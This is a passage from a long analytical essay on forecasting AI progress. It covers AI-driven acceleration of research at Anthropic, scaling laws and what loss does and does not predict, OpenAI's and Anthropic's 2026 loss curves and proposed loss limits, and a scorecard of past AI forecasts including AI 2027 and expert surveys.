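If AI has doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers there much more than twice as fast. Cotra notes that better research improves only algorithms, while the rest of the growth in effective compute comes from chips. On the 80,000 Hours figures, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, or twelvefold together. Doubling that pace means growing 144-fold (12²) a year. Chips still contribute only fourfold, so algorithms must improve 36-fold. That is about 3 to the power 3.3, or 3.3 times the previous pace. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of the acceleration are both uncertain.

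She then assumes that labour and computing power matter equally and can replace each other fairly easily, as in the right-hand column of the table above. This makes the speedup in labour the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so she guesses that today's labour speedup has to be about tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside the company. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, but they may be exaggerating. Cotra's figure would also be quite different with another value of ρ.

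The calculation is evidence against the most pessimistic column, ρ = −1. In that column, no speedup in labour could make algorithms improve more than twice as fast, but METR's central estimate implies that they are already improving faster than that. If the true acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times, algorithms need to improve only 1.7 times as fast to produce it, and that column could still be right.

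A second limit comes from work that AI can't do at all. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast. Wiblin cites a rule of thumb METR uses, that a model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks always succeeds on about a third of them, sometimes on another third, and never on the rest. More attempts help only with the middle third, so a company can't yet do without its staff. Cotra (2026) counts AI research as fully automated in *Six milestones for AI automation* when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. Full automation would remove the limit from human work, but experiments would still limit the speed of research.

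Forecasters who weigh these limits differently still take a fast outcome seriously. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so his forecast has the early peak and long tail that the compute slowdown also produces.

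### Whether AI could find a different paradigm

All this evidence is about improving current methods. Developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, and a model could be excellent at making LLMs more efficient without ever finding a replacement for them.

However, new learning methods are easier to test than the results of most open-ended work. If what AI lacks is the ability to learn a skill from little data, a program can measure how much data each new method needs. Automated researchers could then try thousands of methods, much as an OpenAI model tried one approach after another until it disproved the conjecture on unit distances. Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that AI could predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

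An important new method may do badly at first. Neural networks did worse than other methods on many problems for decades, until computers were powerful enough to train deep ones. An automated researcher that learned from quick, checkable successes would probably have given up on them. To avoid this mistake, it would have to test unpromising methods at large scale, which uses computing power, or recognise a good idea before the results support it.

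Models are still weak at that kind of judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers on 77% of the 92 pairs they kept. Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The test measures agreement with experts, so a model would lose points for correctly disagreeing with them. Claude also wrote all the proposals, so there may have been few radical ideas to recognise.

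AI might speed up the arrival of the next paradigm without having to come up with it. Steven Byrnes suspects that the next paradigm is already in development somewhere obscure. If so, a researcher who now spends a year building and testing it could do so in weeks with AI's help. But if Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is right that more research time yields few more fundamental ideas, automation would shorten the development of a new paradigm much more than its discovery.

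Companies would also have to direct their automated researchers at the problem. They have little reason to do so while LLMs are improving quickly, but if progress stalled, they could move a huge automated workforce to the search for alternatives almost immediately. Its usefulness would depend on when progress stalled. In 2024 the workforce would have been chatbots that could barely finish an hour's programming, while at the end of 2026 it would be agents that choose experiments more efficiently than experts, at least on short problems with clear scores.

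## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

Whether anyone would see such a stall coming depends on how well people can forecast progress from developers' inputs, such as compute and data. People who call scaling predictable are usually referring to scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training text and the training compute. These curves can be very accurate, but they only predict loss. Forecasting AGI from them also requires knowing what benchmark scores a given loss leads to, what useful work a model with those scores can do, and when developers will reach that point.

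### From compute to loss

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since even the best possible model can't predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second and third terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite text, respectively. *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34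 and β = 0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla. It gives 1.99 for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The two models took about the same compute to train, and Chinchilla performed better, as predicted.

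A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training text would need a hundred times the compute. Its loss would be about 1.81, and the part above the floor *E* would halve, from 0.25 to 0.12. The first tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by 0.07 and the second by 0.05. If compute grew at a steady rate and nothing else changed, loss would fall ever more slowly.

The formula holds only for the network design, training method and dataset to which its five numbers were fitted. The floor depends on the text, and is lower for code than for conversation because code is more predictable. A better design or cleaner data makes the penalties smaller, and the proportion of code in the training text affects which tasks the model does well.

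The floor, *E*, is uncertain even for the original experiments. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the results and found an *E* of 1.82. The other fitted values also changed, so the predicted loss for Chinchilla stayed almost the same, at about 1.97. But under the new fit, further scaling could remove only 0.16 of that loss, compared with 0.25 under the original. Fits that closely match each other on existing models can therefore imply different amounts of remaining improvement.

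Within a single project, forecasts of loss can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the model's compute. A developer that has settled on a method can therefore estimate the loss before paying for the full run, but it can't do this for a model it will train five years later with methods nobody has invented yet.

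### From loss to benchmark scores

In 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that loss falls smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80% right.

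In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. They listed dozens of examples, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. If most important abilities were emergent, accurate forecasts of loss would be nearly useless for predicting what AI can do.

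Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. If a ten-character answer earns a mark only when every character is right, accuracy of 60%, 80% and 95% per character gives scores of 0.6%, 11% and 60%. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. When they gave partial credit instead, the jumps in arithmetic mostly disappeared. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

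Forecasters can therefore measure the smooth quantity on small models and calculate when the harsh score will rise. But users often care about the harsh score, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The choice of metric also doesn't explain every case. Du (2024) compared models' losses with their results on 12 datasets and found that loss predicted performance regardless of the size of the model or its training set. On some tasks, however, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, even with scores that gave partial credit. The threshold was the same for all of these tasks. Someone who knows the threshold can forecast when the next model will pass it, but researchers found it by looking at models on both sides of it.

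OpenAI likewise could predict some of GPT-4's results from smaller models but not others. It predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from training runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. On a different test, in which the model judges whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed that trend, and extrapolating from the earlier models could not have predicted the reversal.

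Later work found task scores harder to predict than the programming result suggested. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data on how task scores change with scale. Scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the rest, they were too noisy, rose suddenly, got worse with scale or showed no trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could make a predictable task unpredictable.

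Benchmark scores are hard to predict from loss partly because many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model's answer depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. Training makes the right continuation more probable, but it can also make a plausible wrong option more probable, and the loss doesn't measure which gained more.

Forecasters can reduce these problems. Averaging over many tasks cancels some of the quirks of individual tasks. Letting a model try each problem many times gives it a measurable success rate even on problems it would nearly always fail on the first attempt. Predicting the score directly from compute also helps, because errors build up when forecasters predict the loss first and then the score. But these methods work best on families of models that share a training recipe, and the largest models in such studies usually have fewer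 than 20 billion parameters.

Loss is a useful but incomplete predictor of scores across different developers' models. Ivanov's formula for downloadable models accounts for 90% of the variation in their ECI scores, but it requires each model's release date as well as its loss. To predict a score from loss, forecasters therefore also need to predict how much developers will improve models after pretraining, and reasoning models show that these improvements can be large.

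### From scores to useful abilities

We could forecast next year's ECI score and still not know what a model with that score could do. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, when OpenAI published its models' losses, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Benchmarks are closer to real work than loss is, but Naam's comparison of benchmark results with internal data from OpenAI and Google suggests that benchmarks are still far from it.

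The same improvement in AI could look steady on one scale and explosive on another. The ECI frontier rises in a straight line by about 15 points a year, while time horizons at their recent pace grow tenfold a year, so each additional ECI point corresponds to a time horizon about 17% longer. The data don't establish either scale as the true one. The size of an ECI point depends on the assumption that success on every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not be worth as much to an employer as a rise from 160 to 170.

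An employer also needs a model to be good enough at every essential part of a job. An AI café manager with excellent scores in accounting and scheduling would still be unusable if it forged documents. Forecasters would have to predict a model's weakest essential skill, which benchmark averages tend to hide.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on held-out code for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, which gave outsiders their first good look at how loss has changed at a leading company. OpenAI had already used this kind of test to judge GPT-4.5, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. It measured loss on internal code kept out of the training data, because questions from public benchmarks often end up in that data. So OpenAI probably didn't choose the measure in 2026 to make its latest models look good.

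The loss barely changed for most of the period, except that GPT-4.5's was lower, and OpenAI's later models didn't match it until GPT-5.5 in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was then far lower, and an unreleased internal model's was lower still. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the internal model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

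At the newer rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months between February and November 2026, which reduced perplexity by about 11%. Four years at the older rate would have lowered the loss by only 0.09.

The size of the change depends on how one draws the trend lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times the earlier rate. With so few models after February, a single unusual one could shift the slope considerably.

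OpenAI also plotted loss against dates and gave no figures for compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as evidence that pretraining hasn't stopped improving, but wanted to see loss plotted against training compute. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can check whether the models followed a scaling law. Steady growth in compute with a fixed method would have made the loss fall more and more slowly, so either compute grew unevenly, the method changed or the measurement is misleading.

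### Why the loss fell faster

The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved that problem, it could apply all the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime and use the extra compute it had built up. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra's base model. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so there was time for one or more further increases in size. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

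A rough calculation shows that larger training runs could account for much of the fall in loss in METR's fit since February, without any new discovery. If a developer went directly from the largest run of 2022 to the largest possible in 2026, a 200-fold increase on Vladimir Nesov's figures, and used 20 tokens for each parameter, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a fall in loss of about 0.08. That is two thirds of the fall in METR's fit. This comparison is rough because the formula's numbers describe general text, not code, and OpenAI may not have trained anything that large.

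Better algorithms probably supplied some of the rest, and a delay in scaling would make those gains arrive in a burst too. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a network design that uses only some of its parameters for each token saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations, or slightly less, but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that can't enlarge its runs gets little from such improvements until it can, and then it gets the benefit of all of them at once. This makes it hard to divide the credit between size and algorithms, since neither would have achieved as much alone.

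AI assistance is the explanation that matters most for timelines, because help from AI could keep growing. The timing partly fits. Useful coding agents appeared in November 2025, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. But a base model released in February or March 2026 would have depended mostly on research done before those agents existed. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks the large effect is still ahead, and that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, partly made by AI, could come as early as 2027. AI assistance therefore explains the models from late 2026 better than it explains the bend in the graph.

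The bend could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one splits text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even for an equally good model. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4 would look smaller than it was. That could explain some of the flat stretch in 2024 but not a sharp fall two years later. OpenAI also admits that it held out only a small amount of code, which makes every loss in the series less certain.

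Toby Ord has raised the more serious doubt that recent models train on more code than older ones did, which would make them better at predicting code but not necessarily at anything else. Raschka, who believes the progress is real, also mentions adjusting the amount of code in the training text as a possible source of gains. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had warned against assuming that loss on one kind of text is a good guide to loss on others, so they built a test covering 546 kinds of English and code.

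Ivanov's data make this doubt less worrying. He measured the losses of his downloadable models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all published after the models' training data ended. He also corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three measures correlated strongly, and using one instead of another hardly changed his results. However, losses on single datasets agreed less well, and OpenAI's codebase is closer to a single dataset than to a broad sample of code.

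The most likely main cause seems to be catching up, through larger runs and a backlog of ideas. If so, averaging over the whole series makes more sense than extending its last segment. The loss has fallen by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year since 2022, about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. The unreleased model's even lower loss shows that the fast fall hadn't ended in November, but a company with unused compute and ideas could make several such improvements before using them up. If the loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, catching up will no longer be enough to explain it.

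### Anthropic's loss and the missing jump in scores

On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, so Anthropic's curve bends less. The companies used different datasets, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their levels.

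The difference in shape supports the idea that OpenAI was catching up. If AI assistance were the main cause, the bend should be at least as sharp at Anthropic, where METR found the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research. AI assistance could still have contributed to the smaller acceleration that both companies seem to share.

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits for loss, and not go below each limit until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan responded that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warned that it misses the gains from RL, and therefore much of what makes a model capable. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries that the limits would give companies a reason to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could spend the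 waiting time finding better ways to train.

Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if his results for downloadable models hold for the leading companies. A company might also get around the limit by raising its model's loss on purpose. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every word containing a Z. If companies adopt limits on loss, forecasts based on loss will become less reliable, because developers will have reasons to improve their models in ways that loss doesn't measure.

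The ECI also did not speed up at the time of the bend in OpenAI's loss, and neither did the METR Capability Index, a similar benchmark score that Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update. If lower loss means a more intelligent model, a sevenfold change in how fast loss improved should have been visible in both.

In a December 5 research note that Techkoll describes, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas benchmarks usually let it write thousands of tokens before it answers, and models differ in how much they gain from this. A developer can therefore raise benchmark scores by teaching a model to use its output better, with hardly any change in loss. At OpenAI, the balance between this kind of improvement and better pretraining may have shifted over time. In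 a hypothetical example, its models gain 13 ECI points from better use of their output and 2 from better pretraining in 2025, then 5 and 10 in 2026. The index would rise by 15 points in both years, but loss would start falling much faster in 2026.

Other evidence fits this account. According to Epoch AI, progress on the ECI sped up in 2024, just as models began to write out their reasoning. nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI has been steady since then, which one would also expect if pretraining took over as the other gains slowed. But the hypothesis comes from a METR note, which gets less review than METR's reports and doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view. It would be easy to test with the right data. If it is correct, scores on questions that models must answer immediately, without reasoning, should have jumped in 2026. If they didn't, either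 the fall in loss is partly an artefact or predicting code better has stopped making models much more able.

Forecasts depend on whether the account is right. If it is, a new way to use output as productive as the reasoning methods of 2024 would now add to rapid gains in pretraining, and the indices would rise faster. If it is not, falling loss is a poor guide to anything a user would notice.

### From loss to a date

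Even if some level of loss corresponded to AGI, the date would depend on how fast the loss falls. The table shows when OpenAI's best released model would reach three invented targets, starting from the end of November 2026, at the two rates in METR's fit and at the average rate since 2022.

| Further fall in loss needed | At 0.156 a year | At 0.045 a year | At 0.022 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | March 2027 | January 2028 | March 2029 |
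| 0.1 | July 2027 | February 2029 | June 2031 |
| 0.2 | March 2028 | May 2031 | January 2036 |

All three rates come from one company's record over about four years, and the dates they give for the same target differ by up to eight years. The targets are at least as uncertain, and the largest may be out of reach, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how low the loss on its code can go. Improvements after pretraining also let a model with a given loss do more each year, so the loss that AGI requires, if there is one, is rising towards the current level.

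The scaling law contributes very little to this uncertainty. If a developer's prediction of its next model's loss is wrong by 0.01, the forecast date moves by about three weeks at the fastest rate in the table and five and a half months at the slowest. Forecasters would learn much more from knowing what a model with a loss 0.1 lower could do than from measuring loss more precisely, but the only reliable way to find out has been to train the model.

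## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasters have made dated predictions about AI progress for years, and many can now be scored because their dates have passed. These include forecasts of measures, such as the next year's benchmark scores or revenue, and of events, such as AI winning a gold medal in mathematics. Most forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet because their dates are still in the future, so they are worth studying mainly for how they have changed over time.

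### Benchmarks, time horizons and revenue

Over the 18 months to October 2026, most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but also underestimated progress. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

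Todd also scored his own forecasts, most of which he made for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
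| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

He was more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks, but progress was still much faster than he expected. He may have been too optimistic only about revenue. He expected frontier companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

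One group forecast benchmark results well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored end-of-2025 forecasts from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals recruited through X and a newsletter. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and the result was 81%. Their worst miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and the best score was 82%. Some people therefore predicted AI progress in 2025 well, so the experts' errors in Todd's comparison were not inevitable.

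The same people badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the total was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. If they extrapolated from the figure they were given, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, while it actually grew about 4.8-fold. In that case, the outdated starting figure accounts for nearly half of the error, and faster growth than they expected accounts for the rest.

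In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours, though she doubted that METR would be able to measure it. She raised her estimate because of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which by then had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people more than eight hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours falls inside her January range. It comes from harder tasks, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but her January forecast currently looks better than the revised one.

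### Competitions, theorems and public claims

Mathematics produced the largest surprises. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

Forecasters then made the same mistake about unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the solution could take several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave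 a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2040. If the September solution holds up, this has already happened, although the forecast implied only about a 6% chance each year, assuming a constant chance over 15 years. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Public claims by well-known people have erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard on a small website, had settled five claims by August. Only the forecast of the Olympiad gold medal was right. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, but neither happened. Sam Altman had expected agents to join the workforce in 2025, which they hadn't by the site's standard. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code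 by then, and it wasn't.

Four misses out of five seems hard to reconcile with Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The scoring explains part of the difference, because a claim that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's own code by mid-2026, so Amodei's claim was late rather than absurd, at least for his own company. Hinton's was much further off. The site also picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

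The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record. It has graded 69 of its own predictions, made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It's hard to say whether that is good, because the predictions didn't come with probabilities. If the forecasters thought each prediction had an even chance, 33 hits is about what they should have expected, but if they were nearly certain of all of them, they were badly overconfident.

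### AI 2027 and its pace

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made enough dated predictions that the group could measure how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each prediction a multiplier, which is 1 if reality is on schedule and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it around October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so the multiplier is roughly a third.

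Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the scores were averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. The result was 58 to 66%, depending on the kind of average. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August 2026, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the grade to between 70 and 90%. It also left out some old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the two grades aren't fully comparable.

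One of those benchmark predictions clearly failed. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI also sped up software research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much it was already helping when they wrote. They expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of at most two months. Their largest error was overestimating the growth in public attention, which barely rose in the survey they had chosen to measure it. Contrary to the scenario, China hadn't merged its AI projects by mid-2026. Revenue was higher than predicted. The scenario's largest company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

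The grade for time horizons depends on what counts as the prediction. At the end of 2025, METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecast's model, but 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The central run also implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's figure in September was about three hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings in under four months, so this prediction will almost certainly fail, even though it was on schedule at the end of 2025.

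The authors use the grade to forecast when AI will take over coding. In the scenario this happens at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace it would take 32 months, which gives late 2027, and at 75% it would happen in mid-2027. Both dates assume that real progress keeps the same pace relative to the scenario, in which progress accelerates. A single percentage also hides differences between parts of the scenario. Within three months of the August grade, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later.

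Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, even though it predicted faster progress than has occurred. It described the course of events its authors thought was the single most likely, but their median dates were later, so they expected actual progress to be somewhat slower.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had already published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, a year-by-year description of the next five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions mostly held up and its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, which didn't happen. The 421 forecasters made a similar mistake when they expected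 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found similarly mixed results for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, in which he predicted AGI by 2027. Three of his eight main predictions were on track, two were unresolved and two were too early to grade. The only clear failure was his prediction that open models would fade, which depended on companies' and governments' choices as much as on technology.

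### How the sceptics did

Sceptics of scaling have published fewer numerical forecasts, so there is less of a record to judge. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus wrongly dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". Andrej Karpathy was also wrong when he said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade, and he changed his mind two months later.

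The sceptics have been right that radiologists would still have jobs and that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected this too, so it doesn't count against them.

Epoch AI's survey offers the fairest comparison, since everyone answered the same questions. People who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the 2025 forecasts than people who expected it later, but the difference could be due to chance. The survey is a weak test of scepticism, because 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040. But it shows that someone can have long timelines and still forecast benchmarks accurately. Ege Erdil, for example, expects high scores but thinks they are less informative about real work.

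Both camps tend to be overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. People were similarly overconfident on every question.

Even if AGI doesn't arrive soon, that will be only weak evidence for the most extreme sceptical forecasts over more moderate ones. Bouchard gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of AGI before the end of 2032. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that outcome will have been only about 1.4 times as likely under Bouchard's forecast as under a forecast of 30% (0.999/0.7). If it has arrived, that will have been at least 300 times as likely under the 30% forecast.

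### Did the trends change, or did people ignore them?

AI researchers used to forecast AI progress reasonably well. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened and concluded that, overall, they had been "just right". There were errors in both directions, as AI was writing school essays sooner than predicted but still couldn't fold laundry, which was expected earlier. Progress then sped up in 2024, and forecasts based on the older trend became too slow.

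In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last. Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible at the time, but progress turned out to be faster than he forecast. Cotra's January forecast was similar, only a little above the old trend.

By spring 2026, forecasters had less excuse for expecting the old rate of progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate from before the speedup. A doubling every four months would have given more than six hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Claude Mythos at three hours and six minutes. The experts' forecast may still turn out to be right by luck, because the best public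 models were still at about three hours in September.

The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain as a mistake about which trend to follow. They expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability by 2030. Starting from their median forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, that is only 1.2 doublings in three or four years, or at least two years per doubling. The two medians together imply that progress would slow well below even the old trend, although they needn't describe any one expert's view. Superforecasters expected the eight-hour mark in 2028, and the public expected it in 2037.

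Percentages also mislead people about how fast benchmark scores are improving. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise as just two percentage points will expect many more years of slow progress, and then be surprised when scores climb quickly through the middle of the scale.

Forecasting the theorems involved a different kind of error, because there was no trend in solved Millennium problems to extend. Todd had expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. FrontierMath scores rose faster than he expected, and the gap was also smaller than he expected. People who had forecast FrontierMath scores perfectly could still have failed to predict the theorems.

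### Medians for AGI

In the institute's 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters both put the chance of AGI this century at 80%. Assuming it does arrive this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. These dates are much later than the 2027 and 2028 forecasts that people who extrapolate trends now give, partly because of the question the survey asked.

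The question asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A system that meets the definition in 2035 wouldn't count until a majority of the experts agreed, and they might argue about it for years. The definition also covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI couldn't yet do could delay the date. A prediction that a company will claim to have AGI is much easier to score. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, expected such a claim, probably in 2026 or 2027.

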